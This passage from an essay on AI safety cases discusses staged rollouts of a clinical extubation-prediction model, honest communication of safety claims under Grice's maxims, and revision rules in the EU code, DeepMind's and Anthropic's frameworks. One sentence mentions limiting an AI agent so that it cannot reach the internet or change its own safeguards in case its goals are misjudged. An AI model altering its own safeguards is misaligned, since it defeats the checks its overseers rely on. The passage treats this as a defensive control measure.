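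The same rule can help people choose the size of each stage. At an error rate of 3%, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions, and a doctor would see those only afterwards. In general, if *n* cases have passed without error and the next stage is *k* times as large, the expected number of errors at the limit is

(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*

The result does not depend on *n*, so the number of errors that planners must be willing to risk depends on how much each stage grows. Twelve wrong acne creams may be tolerable, since most would do little damage and the patient can stop using them, but twelve wrong extubations would be much worse. For extubations, the hospital might therefore follow 100 recommendations without an error with only 50 more before the next review, which would risk 1.5 errors instead of 12.

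Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar strategy for aircraft. Initially, a regulator needs confidence only that the first few aircraft will be safe for a few months. If they are, their record is evidence that a larger fleet will be safe too. The regulator still needs strong reasons beforehand to think the design has few or no dangerous faults.

Starting with a small number of users offers less protection when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the first stage is nearly as dangerous as the last. Developers can also limit what such a system is able to do. An AI agent that cannot reach the internet or change its own safeguards can do less damage, even if its developers are wrong about its goals.

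### Telling people what the claim leaves out

A narrow safety claim does little good if patients understand it as a broad one. Kaas and Habli suggest judging conversations about safety by four kinds of rule, or "maxims", from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), say only what is relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

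In one imagined conversation, a patient asks a clinician how they can be sure the system will correctly predict when the patient is ready for extubation. The clinician replies that such procedures always carry some risk, but the machine only assists and its predictions match the clinician's own judgement. The clinician is "confident it will correctly predict" the right time.

Kaas and Habli consider this a good answer for someone without medical training. It is short and relevant, and it mentions risk. But it violates Grice's maxims of quality because it overstates what the clinician knows. In the test by Jia and colleagues, 18 of every 100 "ready" predictions were wrong, so the clinician lacks the evidence to be confident about the prediction for any one patient.

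It also gives the wrong reason for trusting the system. The clinician can catch the machine's mistakes only by disagreeing with it, and this is what protects the patient. A more accurate answer would be that the machine is sometimes wrong, so the clinician will test the patient's breathing before removing the tube, and staff can put the tube back if necessary. This answer is as short as the original and no more technical.

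The mistake may come from the aim Kaas and Habli set for these conversations, which is to persuade the listener to accept a safety claim they assume is true. In practice, the clinician cannot assume this, and a persuasive answer would work just as well if the claim were false. A better aim is for the patient to end up about as confident as the evidence warrants.

Another of their conversations comes closer to this. A regulator asks whether the model would behave differently without information about age, gender and ethnicity. The developer admits that nobody has trained such a version, but says they have reason to believe that removing the information would not reduce the risk of bias. The regulator can tell that this is an expectation, not a test result, and can ask for the reasons.

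### What current frameworks require

Some rules for advanced AI already include parts of this approach. The most detailed are in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a developer that has signed the code must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

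The developer must also revise its report if it has reason to believe that something, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities, has seriously undermined the justification. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally provide an update at least every six months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires an internal body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached certain dangerous levels of ability, and provides for later updates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

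These documents treat safety claims as open to revision, but they let developers decide how much doubt is acceptable. The EU's requirement to state the conditions under which a justification would fail is the most useful of these rules for outsiders, because they can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, did not state how long its argument would remain valid.

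### Whether admitting fallibility excuses weak evidence

All of these methods carry the risk that a company required to admit uncertainty will learn to do so fluently and release its system anyway. Its managers might argue that no safety case can be certain, so nobody should criticise theirs for being uncertain. They could also classify problems as residual doubts because they are expensive to solve, much as the Nimrod's safety case left 40% of its hazards open.

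Every safety claim could be wrong, so the possibility of error is not a reason to accept any particular one. The hospital's evidence about patients who will need the tube again is weak because nobody has finished testing the model on them, not because human knowledge is limited. The hospital can fix this by finishing the tests.

Fallibility also strengthens the duty to look for mistakes. A team that could be wrong about a fatal risk needs to search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong, and to watch for signs of trouble once the system is in use. It needs to search harder when the possible harm is greater. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a counter-case. That team has the easier task, because one strong defeater is enough to undermine the safety case.

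This reply explains what people ought to do, but a company under pressure may not do it. BlackBerry QNX concedes that someone trying to get an inadequate product certified may not want to expose the weak points of an argument. The hospital could therefore require someone who gains nothing from the launch to sign for each accepted doubt, with the reason for accepting it and a review date. Until the new test is complete, that person should refuse to sign for the doubt about patients who will need the tube again, and the model should keep running without showing clinicians its advice.
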